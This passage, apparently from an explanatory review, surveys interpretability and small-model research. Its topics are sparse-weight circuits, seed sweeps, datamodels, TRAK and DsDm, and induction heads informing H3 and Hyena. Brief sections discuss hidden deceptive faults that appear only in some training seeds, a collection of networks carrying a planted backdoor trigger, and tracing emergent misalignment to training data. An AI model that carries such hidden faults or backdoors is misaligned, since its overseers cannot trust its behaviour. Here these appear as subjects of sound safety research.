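Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the complete model did make it on long lists. They also put an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a simple list, which raised the average and made the model wrongly write two brackets after the list. Both predictions could easily have failed, so their success supports the explanation better than the neat diagram does.

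The diagram, which has 7 nodes and 4 connections, also makes the circuit look more isolated than it is. The channels in it have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers left out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 more connections. They also rescaled two nodes to make up for parts they considered redundant. They think it would be hard to trace this circuit without examples of the task.

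The circuit for remembering a variable's type is even less tidy. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program first gives it a value. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that place and copies the type from there. The researchers believe this account but describe the circuit as only partly interpretable.

### Why the models cost so much

Most of the extra computation is multiplication by zero. The fastest parts of an AI chip multiply whole blocks of numbers, as large as 128 by 256. If only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of that size contains about 33 nonzero weights and more than 32,000 zeros, but the chip does as much work as it would for a full block.

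A program could skip the zeros by using the chip's other circuits, which do not need solid blocks. On Nvidia's H100, these circuits perform about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the specialised ones. Gao and colleagues found that the slower circuits finish sooner when fewer than 1 per cent of the weights are nonzero. In theory, doing a thousandth of the arithmetic at a sixteenth of the speed would take about a sixtieth of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because collecting scattered numbers from memory is slow.

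Skipping zeros would still leave other inefficiencies in training. The program has to calculate an update for every weight, including the zeros, to determine which zeros should become nonzero again. The optimiser also stores running averages for every weight, and training became noticeably worse when the researchers kept only the most important averages. The model also has to start with all its weights nonzero, and many of its neurons end up never activating.

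The researchers set aside most of their ideas for making the models more efficient, because rebuilding their software would have slowed down their experiments. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra wiring to carry each weight to the right place, leaving less room for arithmetic. Partly for this reason, the researchers call the models "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

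Limiting activations instead of weights takes much less compute. The model that Korznikov and colleagues trained on children's stories needed eight times as many neurons per layer as an ordinary model with the same loss, but far less than 100 times the compute. In 14 of 15 examples, a circuit of no more than 50 neurons gave nearly the same probability for the next word as the full model, and the median circuit had 12. However, each of those neurons still connects to all the channels, so nobody could draw the circuits with every weight shown, as Gao and colleagues did.

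### Do ordinary models work the same way?

The long lists that caused errors in the sparse model also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. This is the best evidence that findings transfer from sparse models to ordinary ones, because Gao and colleagues found the weakness by reading a sparse circuit. It does not prove that the ordinary models also count brackets by averaging, since other methods could fail on long lists too. The two kinds of model also predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two ordinary models trained from different random seeds. That is weaker evidence, because some tokens are probably hard to predict by any method.

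A more direct approach is to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one with **bridges**, which translate the activations of one model into those of the other. The researchers train the sparse model and the bridges together. In some training passes, the ordinary model runs the first few layers, then a bridge passes its activations to the sparse model, which runs the rest. In others, the sparse model starts and the ordinary one finishes. Training pushes the final predictions to match those of the ordinary model alone.

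The researchers tested the bridge on a pair of four-layer models, one sparse and one ordinary. They found the channel in the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark, and worked out how it would change if a double mark became a single one. When they translated that change through the bridge and applied it to the ordinary model, that model's probability of writing a single mark rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a smaller effect.

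Gao and colleagues acknowledge that these results are preliminary. They show that the ordinary model responds to a change in the expected way, but not that it normally computes the answer with the same circuit. Caution is warranted because the parasite features that Sutter and colleagues found also responded correctly to interventions through a linear mapping. A bridge also requires training a new sparse model for every ordinary one, which is expensive. To reduce the cost for a frontier system, Gao and colleagues suggest training the sparse model only on a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests.

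More broadly, the researchers hope that models of all sizes reuse the same basic circuit patterns, or motifs, so that people could catalogue them in sparse models and then look for them in frontier systems. Their main aim, according to their announcement of the work, is to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on about 300 billion tokens. At six FLOPs per weight per token, this took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs. A sparse equivalent would need 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ if sparse training still took 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. The largest AI companies could afford that, but it would be an extraordinary sum to spend on an interpretability experiment.

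Nobody has tested whether the motifs exist at that scale. When Gao announced the paper on the Alignment Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would extend to, for example, a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. According to the paper, circuits for complex behaviour might be too large for people to read, or might have no simple description. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) likewise gives "no guarantee" that the approach will extend to more capable systems.

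It may be possible to get sparse circuits from an ordinary model without training a new one. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each table of weights *W* with a product of two sparse tables:

*W* ≈ *A* · *B*

Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others, so researchers can ablate it like a neuron. After replacing all 48 attention and neuron tables in GPT-2 and adjusting the remaining weights, they reached a loss of 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but it needed 2.9 billion tokens, compared with 21 million for the modified GPT-2.

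This comparison favours the new method because it leaves out the text that GPT-2 had already learned from, and because the rival model was only about 68 per cent sparse, compared with 99.9 per cent for OpenAI's sparsest models. Even so, the method addresses the main weakness of sparse training, because it starts from a model that people already use. Yan and colleagues also tried it on a model with 27 billion weights, but they replaced only one table in that model.

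### Small circuits can mislead

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third. But the pruning program could also find circuits for things the model did not do.

In one test, Drori used pruning to look for a circuit that completes "when leo went to the woods," with "is", and the same sentence about a girl with "when". No model trained on stories would make these nonsensical completions, but pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that made them more than 95 per cent of the time. A circuit for the sensible task of choosing between "he" and "she" needed about 10 nodes.

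Another test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the model has to choose a pronoun that matches the first name. Every pruning example paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Drori ran the pruning program 100 times with different random choices, and 77 runs found a circuit that was accurate enough. Many of these circuits relied on the second name and failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right 81 per cent of the time on such sentences.

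Some of these circuits do not describe the model at all, unlike in the XOR networks, where there were several valid circuits for one behaviour. Some nodes changed their meaning when the rest of the network was frozen. For example, one node responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned one. A commenter on Drori's post suggested that this happens because a program that can freeze any nodes can choose a set whose effects cancel out in just the right way. The commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which excluded nodes to switch back on, so that a circuit passes only if it works whichever of them are on.

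Drori blames the pruning program and does not conclude that sparse training is a mistake. He also replaced the excluded activations with zero, and he thinks the averages that Gao and colleagues used may give more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues had already warned that their circuits do not meet the stricter standard of **causal scrubbing**. Under that test, researchers must be able to replace any irrelevant node's activation with one from an unrelated text, and to swap any two activations that supposedly mean the same thing.

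The criticism matters less for the string and bracket circuits, which the researchers checked by hand. The bracket circuit also correctly predicted mistakes in the complete model. The criticism matters more for the sixteenfold difference in size, which depends much more on the pruning program. The program could exploit ordinary models in the same way, so the comparison may still be fair, but nobody has repeated it with a stricter test.

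### Explaining single weights

A circuit explains how a few weights work together on one task, but the same weights may do something else in other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines whether a single weight has one role everywhere. The paper's program removes a weight, finds the places in the text where the predictions change most, and has a language model describe those places with a short piece of code. For example, one weight mattered only at the Python keywords "import" and "from".

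The program tests a description by restoring the removed weight only where the description applies. The description passes only if this repairs at least 75 per cent of the damage from removing the weight, and restoring it everywhere else repairs no more than 25 per cent. A description that covers over half the text fails automatically because it would be almost uninformative.

On new text, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model reliably passed, compared with 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. The two models were trained on very different data. Drori's models make a fairer comparison because they had the same design and training text. In those, 9.6 per cent passed in the sparse model and 1.5 per cent in the ordinary one.

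Sparsity makes single weights easier to explain, but most nonzero weights remain unexplained. Some may have roles that the short code descriptions cannot express, because these descriptions rarely cover more than two or three neighbouring tokens. The test also shows only when a weight matters, not what it does. The result is still useful independent support for sparse training, because it does not use the pruning program that Drori criticised.

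### Are ordinary networks readable after all?

Some researchers now doubt that ordinary networks are as tangled as advocates of sparse training assume. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons describe a model's behaviour about as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in language models are sparse and predictable and can be described briefly.

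In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues that the field misread its classic examples of superposition. The last layer of one early image classifier had seemed impossible to interpret. After some standard improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, at least 99 per cent of its neurons were easy to interpret. His working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights.

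If Cammarata is right, researchers may not need 100 times as much compute to get a model with readable neurons, but they might still want one with readable connections. Turner and colleagues point out that even perfectly clear concepts share the channels between layers, so interference weights would remain. A sparse model avoids most of this problem because it has so few connections. The dispute is too recent to have been settled.

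### If sparse models became cheap

Gao and colleagues want to make sparse models more efficient with faster software for sparse multiplication and better ways to revive inactive neurons. They also want to combine sparse weights with mixture-of-experts, a common commercial design that runs only part of the model on each token. If these changes cut the efficiency penalty from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 10, they would greatly help interpretability researchers, but companies would still have no reason to switch. Even a sparse model as efficient as an ordinary one would be easier to understand but no more powerful. Sparse models would speed up AI progress only if they became more efficient than ordinary ones, which is unlikely given the researchers' own argument about hardware.

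Companies that want sparse models for commercial reasons also had plenty of earlier work to draw on. In 1990, Yann LeCun and colleagues published a method for removing unneeded weights, and engineers have since studied the subject to make networks smaller and faster. Gao and colleagues describe their training method as similar to an earlier one by Evci and colleagues, and they also took the gradual removal of weights from earlier work. Nvidia's chips can already skip zeros when at least two in every group of four weights are zero, which at best doubles their speed. So far ideas seem to have moved mainly from efficiency research into interpretability. Yan and colleagues, for example, took their factorisation from a technique for compressing models.

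Learning to read weights well is more likely to produce spillover. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small ordinary language model, and asked it to improve the model's mathematics without any training. GPT-6 Astra found a fault that made the smaller model repeat itself endlessly. It changed 0.016 per cent of the weights, and the smaller model's score on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

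Sparse models were not used in this, but Gao and colleagues hope that sparse circuits will give AI systems a simpler language for explaining networks. If they do, the explanations could help an AI system repair and improve those networks. The gains would probably be smaller in a frontier system, which is less likely to have such an obvious fault.

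## Retraining the same model thousands of times

Studying a single trained network does not show which of its features would reappear in another copy. For example, the networks that learned modular addition used different frequencies when trained with different seeds. Some researchers therefore train many copies of a model and change only the seed. Others train each copy on a different selection of examples to find out which examples cause which behaviour. Both kinds of experiment use ordinary training, unlike the work on random guessing.

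### Fifty language models

The fifty training runs in *PolyPythias* cover models with 14 million to 410 million weights. Copies of the same size usually got similar test scores, but often by getting different questions right. To measure this, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for answers that match by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ between two copies was about 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, chance agreement is 25 per cent, so a κ of 0.5 means the copies gave the same answer to 62.5 per cent of the questions. Some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing, since models this small get many questions wrong. Even so, two models with the same score are much less alike than one would expect from the score.

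In two of the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million weights, the loss spiked during training and the final scores were more than two standard deviations below the average for that size. A researcher who had trained only one of those two models would have badly underestimated what a model of that size can do.

The researchers also used statistics of the weights, such as their average size, to divide each run into phases. The two bad runs entered one phase too early and later fell back to a previous one. Phases learned from models with 31, 70 or 160 million weights were enough to identify both bad runs among the larger models, but phases learned from the 14-million-weight models were not. This is a small piece of evidence that findings from small models transfer to larger ones, but it rests on only two failures. The method also has little practical use yet, because it needed at least 120,000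 of the 143,000 training steps to make a reliable prediction.

### Abilities that only some copies learn

Ten seeds are too few to show the full range of results, so Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of much smaller models for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). In one experiment they taught 200 copies of a small transformer, at each of several sizes, to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the copies formed two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly failed.

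This bears on a long dispute about whether language models gain some abilities suddenly as they grow. Suppose that a copy scores 90 per cent if it learns an ability and 0 if it does not, and that larger models are more likely to learn it:

| Model size | Copies that learn it | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| Second | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| Third | 60% | 54% | 90% |
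| Largest | 90% | 81% | 90% |

The average rises smoothly, although no copy scores 27 or 54 per cent. A researcher who trains one model of each size will probably see a sudden jump, and could easily see scores of 0, 90, 0 and 90. In the real experiment, the most common score also jumped, while the average and the share of successful copies mostly rose gradually. The main exception was an abrupt improvement between two and three layers, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as evidence that the task needs a minimum depth.

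The same effect can make a larger model look worse. When the task was to count further than in training, the average score fell and then rose again as the models got wider. The successful copies kept improving with width, but over part of the range fewer copies succeeded.

Some apparent jumps come only from strict scoring. A model that gets each digit right 90 per cent of the time gets all 40 right only 1.5 per cent of the time, while 99 per cent accuracy per digit raises this to 67 per cent. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst digit in each answer, which has no such threshold, and the copies still formed two groups.

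Training hundreds of large language models would have cost too much, so the researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about 500 million weights, and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights. They did this with 80 random seeds and trained the resulting copies further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero. At 10 per cent the copies split into two groups, and above 20 per cent they all did about as well as guessing or better. A model three times as large consistently reached that level at 10 per cent. The failing copies mostly had not learned to give their answers in the required format, so the experiment measured a modest ability. The copies also started with mostly the same weights, so they may have varied less than models trained separately from the start.

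### How much one good result proves

A third experiment by Zhao and colleagues more closely resembles the problem of unintended goals. They trained small language models to turn statements into questions. "The dog that can't swim will bark" should become "Will the dog that can't swim bark?", which requires finding the main verb. A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and produces "Can't the dog that swim will bark?" The training questions fitted both rules, so the models could do equally well on familiar sentences with either one. Other sentences in the training data contained hints about English grammar.

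With six layers, most of the 80 copies applied the correct rule every time, but some applied the wrong one every time, even when all the hints favoured the correct rule. Models with three layers differed less, because nearly all of them applied the rules inconsistently and scored around 70 per cent. More capable models can therefore differ more from one another than less capable ones, if they are good enough to follow the wrong rule consistently.

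Suppose that a way of training AI assistants produces a hidden fault with a fraction *q* of seeds, and that researchers have a test which always detects it. The probability that *n* copies all pass is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If the fault affects 30 per cent of seeds, a single copy has a 70 per cent chance of passing. The researchers would need 29 copies without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the fault affects fewer than 10 per cent of seeds. They would need 299 to be as confident that it affects fewer than 1 per cent.

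This matters much more for claims about a training method than for a model that a company plans to release and can test well. Finding no deception in one model trained with a new method is only weak evidence that the next model trained that way will be honest. If the fault appears only in situations that nobody thought to test, as the wrong grammatical rule did, the method's failure rate may be the best evidence available.

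Nobody is likely to get such figures for frontier systems by retraining them many times, because training even one is so expensive. The largest seed study that *PolyPythias* mentions used ten copies of a model with 7 billion weights, and the intermediate versions are not public. Experiments on small models can show that a type of behaviour varies with the seed, but how often it occurs in a frontier system could be very different.

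### Same score, different workings

Networks can also get the same score by different methods. Ann Huang, Kanaka Rajan and colleagues studied this in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. The researchers used four tasks, including comparing two pulses separated by a delay and tracking a position from speed and direction. For each setting, they trained 50 networks from different seeds and stopped training each one at the same level of error.

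The researchers compared the networks' weights, how their internal states changed over time, and how much their errors varied on trials longer than those in training. Harder tasks made the internal states and errors more alike, probably because fewer methods solve a hard task, but made the weights less alike. Wider networks were more alike in all three respects, provided that the researchers held constant how strongly training reshaped the networks' internal features. They did this with the same kind of setup that *Tensor Programs V* uses to copy training settings from small models to large ones.

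The result for wider networks is mildly encouraging for explaining large models, since an explanation of one copy may apply to others, but the most detailed sweep covered only 32 to 512 neurons. When training reshaped the features more strongly, the networks' internal states became more alike on familiar trials, but their errors on longer trials varied more. Huang and colleagues suspect overfitting. Whatever the cause, an auditor who finds that two models work the same way on ordinary inputs cannot assume they will behave alike on unusual ones.

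*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that networks with identical settings fell into a handful of classes. Their activity on familiar inputs partly predicted which class each network belonged to. If this also holds for larger models, researchers might be able to learn the classes from a seed sweep and then work out which one a new model belongs to.

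The volunteer computing project MLC@Home has built a collection that would suit such work. It contains up to 50,000 recurrent networks, 10,000 for each of five simple tasks, all with the same 4,364 connections and biases but different values. A companion collection uses the same tasks but adds a simple backdoor, a secret sequence of three commands that makes the network reverse its next three outputs. With thousands of networks with and without the backdoor, researchers can look for differences that do not depend on a particular seed.

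### Predicting a network from its training data

The largest sweep of this kind varies the training data. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained nearly four million image classifiers on random subsets of two image datasets. About 3.15 million used CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 training images in ten categories, and the rest used satellite images.

The aim was to predict how a network would treat a particular test image, given only a list of the images in its training set. For each test image, the researchers recorded the margin, which is the network's score for the right category minus its highest score for a wrong one. A negative margin means that the network gets the image wrong. They then fitted a formula called a **datamodel**:

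*g*(*S*) = θ₀ + θ₁*z*₁ + θ₂*z*₂ + … + θ_*d* *z*_*d*

Here *S* is the selection of training images, *d* is the number of images available, and *z*ᵢ is 1 if image *i* is in the selection and 0 otherwise. The number θᵢ is the effect of including image *i*. Each test image has its own formula, which on CIFAR-10 has 50,000 such effects.

A case with three training images shows how this works. Suppose that the test image is a cat, *A* and *B* are cats, *C* is a dog that looks like a cat, and θ₀ is zero. Training on each pair gives these margins:

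| Training images | Margin on the test image |
|---|---|
| *A* and *B* | 3 |
| *A* and *C* | 1 |
| *B* and *C* | −2 |

The effects must satisfy θ_A + θ_B = 3, θ_A + θ_C = 1 and θ_B + θ_C = −2. The only solution is θ_A = 3, θ_B = 0 and θ_C = −2, so image *A* raises the margin by 3, *B* has no effect, and *C* lowers it by 2. The formula also predicts a margin of 1 after training on all three images and 3 after training on *A* alone, which the researchers can check by training two more networks.

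With 50,000 images, the equations no longer have an exact solution, partly because the seed also affects every result. Ilyas and colleagues therefore chose the effects that minimised

average squared error + λ · Σ|θᵢ|

The second term pushes the effects of irrelevant images to zero, and λ controls how strongly. Without this term, formulas fitted to 300,000 networks predicted new results less accurately than formulas fitted to 10,000 networks with a well-chosen λ.

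Each network trained on half of CIFAR-10 took 17 seconds on one A100 chip. A machine with eight chips could train 40,000 a day, so the 300,000 networks of this kind took the equivalent of about a week on one such machine.

The formulas were very accurate, even though a sum of separate effects cannot express how training images interact. If *A* and *B* were near-duplicates, for instance, removing either might change nothing while removing both did great damage. On new random selections, the correlation between the predicted and real margins was above 0.99, once the researchers had averaged 100 networks for each selection to remove the influence of the seed. The formulas also worked when the selections were not random. When the researchers removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen images, the correlation between the predicted and real changes was 0.96 on CIFAR-10.

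Many correct answers depended on very little data. For about half of the 300 test images examined, removing about 250 or fewer well-chosen training images was enough to make networks get the answer wrong. For a fifth, removing 40 was enough. The best alternative way of choosing the images needed more than 600 to do the same. Retraining confirmed over 90 per cent of these estimates.

### Tracing bad behaviour to its source

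This method is attractive for alignment because a developer could trace an unwanted behaviour to the training examples responsible, then remove them and train again. The same approach can expose data that an attacker has planted. It does not require understanding the network's circuits, and developers can test the answer directly by retraining without the suspected examples.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) applies a related form of data attribution to emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow kind of bad advice starts to misbehave more generally. It ranks the training examples by their influence on the misbehaviour and tests the rankings by using them to filter the data. Rankings from one model often worked on models of other sizes and even from another family, though a model's own ranking was generally best. A ranking from model A could work well on model B even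 when B's ranking worked less well on A, and rankings from larger models were not always better.

Datamodels have a serious limitation, which follows from the seed sweeps. They predict the average result of a training method and do not explain any particular model. If half the copies trained on certain data become deceptive, a datamodel can identify examples that make deception more likely, but it cannot explain why one copy is deceptive and another is not. Methods that analyse a single model need less compute, but their answers can change with the seed. *Under the Influence* (2026), which tests such methods on small language models, notes this risk but used only one seed because of limited resources.

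Checking attributions by retraining also takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours for this. The 300,000 networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on half of CIFAR-10 would have taken about 1,400 GPU-hours.

### Do large models respond to data in the same way?

If data affect small and large models alike, researchers can do the retraining on small ones. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this in *Small-to-Large Generalization* with language models of 40 million to 760 million weights. They trained models of each size on ten sets of text and measured their loss on six tests. When the small models did better with one set of text than another, the large ones usually did too.

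Models with 57 million weights predicted the effects well, although training them took 175 times less compute than training the largest ones. On some tests they were useful even when their answers were no better than guesses, presumably because the loss can improve slightly before any answers change. The smallest models, which took 370 times less compute, were still reliable on four of the six tests but did noticeably worse on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual and reading questions.

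Khaddaj and colleagues also compared estimates of how individual training images affect a network. They scored the estimates on how well these predicted the order of results across retrained networks, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, estimates from networks a thousand times smaller scored 0.19, compared with 0.21 for estimates from the full-sized network. Using smaller networks made the estimates only slightly worse, but these low-compute estimates were poor at both sizes.

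Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) later found that the comparison can also fail because of the training settings. Their paper, *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared 23 ways of preparing training text, using more than 20,000 training runs and models with up to a billion weights. Researchers usually train every small model with the same settings to make the comparison fair. But different data suit different settings, and a company will tune the settings of its large model to suit the data. In one case, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the ranking of two datasets at the same model size.

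Wang and colleagues explain this with a single training step. If the learning rate is η, the step lowers the test loss by about

η*a* − ½η²*b*

where *a* measures how well the training data match the test and *b* measures how sharply the loss curves. Suppose that one dataset has *a* = 2 and *b* = 10, while another has *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first lowers the loss by 0.0195 and the second by 0.0149. At 0.2, the first lowers it by 0.20 and the second by 0.26, so the order is reversed.

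At very low learning rates the *b* term hardly matters, so Wang and colleagues recommend training the small models at a rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They compared the small models' ranking of the datasets with the ranking from large models tuned separately to each dataset. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was below 0.75 at standard rates and above 0.92 at the lower ones.

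This is some of the best evidence of transfer for any small-model experiment, but it only covers models with up to a billion weights. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that small models alone cannot establish whether a trend continues at larger sizes, so someone has to run the larger experiment. The companies able to do that already have a commercial reason to. According to Wang and colleagues, their data teams routinely use small models to choose training data, so a better way of running those small experiments is useful to them immediately.

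### From millions of networks to four

A company could not train a large language model 300,000 times to find out which documents improve it, which made datamodels themselves look too impractical to be risky. But an accurate measurement, even one that takes this much compute, also gives researchers a way to check approximations that take far less, and a good approximation soon followed.

*TRAK* (2023), by Park, Georgiev and colleagues, replaces most of the retraining with calculation:

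1. Train a few models in the ordinary way.
2. For each training example, calculate its gradient, which describes how small changes to the weights would affect the model's output on that example.
3. Treat the output as if it depended on the weights in a straight line. Under that assumption, a formula gives the approximate effect of leaving out any example, so nobody has to train the model again.
4. Average the estimates from the different models.

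The researchers applied this method to language models and to a model that connects images with text, for which millions of retrainings would have been infeasible. The method's accuracy depends on how well the straight-line assumption holds.

The next step was to choose training data that would improve performance. In *DsDm*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) used TRAK to estimate how about 217 million passages of web text would affect a model's loss on three sets of questions. They averaged each passage's effects over the questions and kept the passages predicted to lower the loss most. The estimates came from just four language models with 125 million weights each.

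A model with 1.3 billion weights trained on the selected text did as well, on average over 15 tests, as a larger model trained with twice the compute on randomly chosen text. Accuracy on questions about news articles rose from 7.5 to 15.6 per cent, but the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 44.9 to 42.3 per cent. The selected passages often looked like advertisements or nonsense, so people would probably not have picked them. Standard filters, which select text resembling Wikipedia or books, did no better than choosing at random.

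The saving would probably be smaller for a leading AI company, because it would not start from randomly chosen web text. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to choose the data. But Engstrom and colleagues argue that this is small next to the compute used to train a large model, and a company could reuse most of the calculations.

Since then, Khaddaj and colleagues have tested how small the models that choose the data can be. The benefit to a model with 760 million weights held up until the smaller model used about a quarter of the larger one's compute, then began to shrink. They also cite other 2024 methods that choose data using a model's own training process, including MATES for initial training and LESS for later training on instructions. No AI company seems to have said publicly that it used DsDm for a commercial model, so the evidence of spillover is limited to capability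 papers and measured savings on fairly small models.

The same people did much of the work at each stage. Ilyas, Park, Leclerc and Mądry worked on both datamodels and TRAK, and Engstrom and Mądry worked on both datamodels and DsDm. They were not trying to keep their work away from capability research, and nobody had promised that datamodels would stay impractical. TRAK and DsDm both received some of their funding from Open Philanthropy, then a major funder of AI safety research. Engstrom and colleagues note that researchers had previously used datamodels mainly to make AI more reliable, for example by detecting planted data. Someone working on datamodels in 2022 who asked "Who will cite my work?" could have found the answer reassuring, but it would have been out of date within two years.

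The research on datamodels may only have made DsDm arrive sooner. Other researchers had already proposed in 2017 using gradients to estimate the influence of training examples, and companies had strong reasons to seek better ways to choose data. DsDm can also be used for safety. Engstrom and colleagues suggest using it to select text that makes a model better aligned from the start of training, which would only require different target questions.

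Seed sweeps have led to nothing comparable. An early warning of failed runs would save companies money, but the one in *PolyPythias* came after more than four-fifths of the training. A company could also train several copies and keep the best, but it would have to pay for every copy.

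## Small experiments that did help commercial AI

Datamodels led to a practical way of choosing training data after about two years, and other small experiments have also proved useful. Interpretability research that began at Anthropic, on models too small for any other use, influenced the design of faster language models. A contest to train a small model as quickly as possible produced a training method that companies now use on models thousands of times larger.

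### A copying circuit in tiny models

In 2021 Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic took apart transformers that had no neurons, only attention, and no more than two layers. In the two-layer models they found **induction heads**, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose that a text mentions "Anna Kowalski" and later reaches "Anna" again. An induction head makes "Kowalski" more likely to come next, even if the name never appeared in the training data. It relies on another head in an earlier layer:

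1. In the first layer, a head copies information about each word to the position of the next word. The position of "Kowalski" now carries a record that the previous word was "Anna".
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the new "Anna" matches that record, so it attends to "Kowalski".
3. It copies "Kowalski" to the current position as a prediction.

The second step uses the result of the first, which is why these heads appeared in the two-layer models but not in the one-layer models. In 2022 the Anthropic group argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt. Their evidence was strongest for small models and more indirect for large ones, but similar heads also appeared in models with billions of weights. The finding transferred unusually well for one that came from toy models. It also gave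 people designing new kinds of language models a reason to check whether those models could do what induction heads do.

### From a circuit to a test

Many researchers wanted a replacement for attention, because attention compares every token with every earlier one. A text 32 times as long therefore needs about 1,000 times as many comparisons. State space models avoid this by carrying a fixed-size memory through the text, so the computation grows nearly in proportion to the length. In 2022 they were still worse than transformers at language, and it was unclear whether this was because of their design or because transformers had benefited from more tuning and better hardware.

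Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, investigated this with two tiny tasks. In the induction task, a model reads a string of letters with a special marker in it, and must remember which letter followed the marker. If the string is "a b # f c d #", the answer is "f". In the associative recall task, the model reads pairs and must complete one of them again. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the answer is "2". They tested models with two layers on short sequences:

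| Design | Induction | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 (their new design) | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

A test on ordinary text would have shown only that the older state space models were worse. The recall tasks suggested why. These models could not reliably remember what came after a particular token, or compare tokens in different parts of a text. Fu and colleagues built H3 to do both. If "3" follows "a" early in a sequence, it works roughly like this:

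1. A short-term memory holds the last few tokens. When the model reads "3", this memory records that the previous token was "a".
2. The model multiplies that record by the current token, which lets "3" into a long-term memory because it came after "a".
3. The long-term memory keeps "3" for the rest of the text.
4. When "a" appears again, a second multiplication lets "3" out as the prediction.

This is much the same algorithm as the one in Anthropic's tiny transformers, but its parts need less compute. The short-term memory replaces the first attention head, and the two multiplications replace the matching.

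The improvement carried over to real text. Fu and colleagues trained models with about 125 million weights and compared their perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. (A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to guessing among 20 equally likely tokens.) Gated State Spaces had a perplexity of 24.0, H3 had 21.0 and a transformer had 20.6, so H3 closed almost nine-tenths of the gap between Gated State Spaces and the transformer.

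Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, relied on toy tasks even more heavily. They describe induction and recall as "mechanistic interpretability benchmarks", and cite both Anthropic's research and the first paper on grokking. Their design, Hyena, uses long convolutions. A convolution adds up earlier tokens with weights that depend only on how far back each token is:

*y*ₜ = Σ *h*ₜ₋ₙ · *u*ₙ

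Here *u*ₙ is the input at position *n*, and *h* gives the weight for each distance. Hyena alternates these sums with multiplications by numbers calculated from the text. The fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm, computes all the sums much faster than attention compares all the pairs.

The researchers used associative recall to choose between six ways of setting *h*. Short sequences with few different tokens showed whether a design could do recall at all. Longer sequences with more different tokens revealed differences between the designs that had passed the easy version. The best option generated *h* with a small neural network, and the resulting two-layer model got 97.2 per cent of answers right on sequences of 131,000 tokens. Designs that did better on the toy tasks also did better on ordinary text, so capability researchers could use the tasks to identify a promising design before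 training a full language model with it.

The savings were smaller than the recall scores would lead one to expect. With 355 million weights, Hyena almost matched a transformer's perplexity (9.2 against 9.1) and used 18 per cent less compute. The smallest Hyena model saved almost no compute. Hyena was 100 times as fast as optimised attention on texts of 64,000 tokens but slower on texts of 4,000. The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that the saving shrinks as texts get shorter.

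### The toy task was too easy

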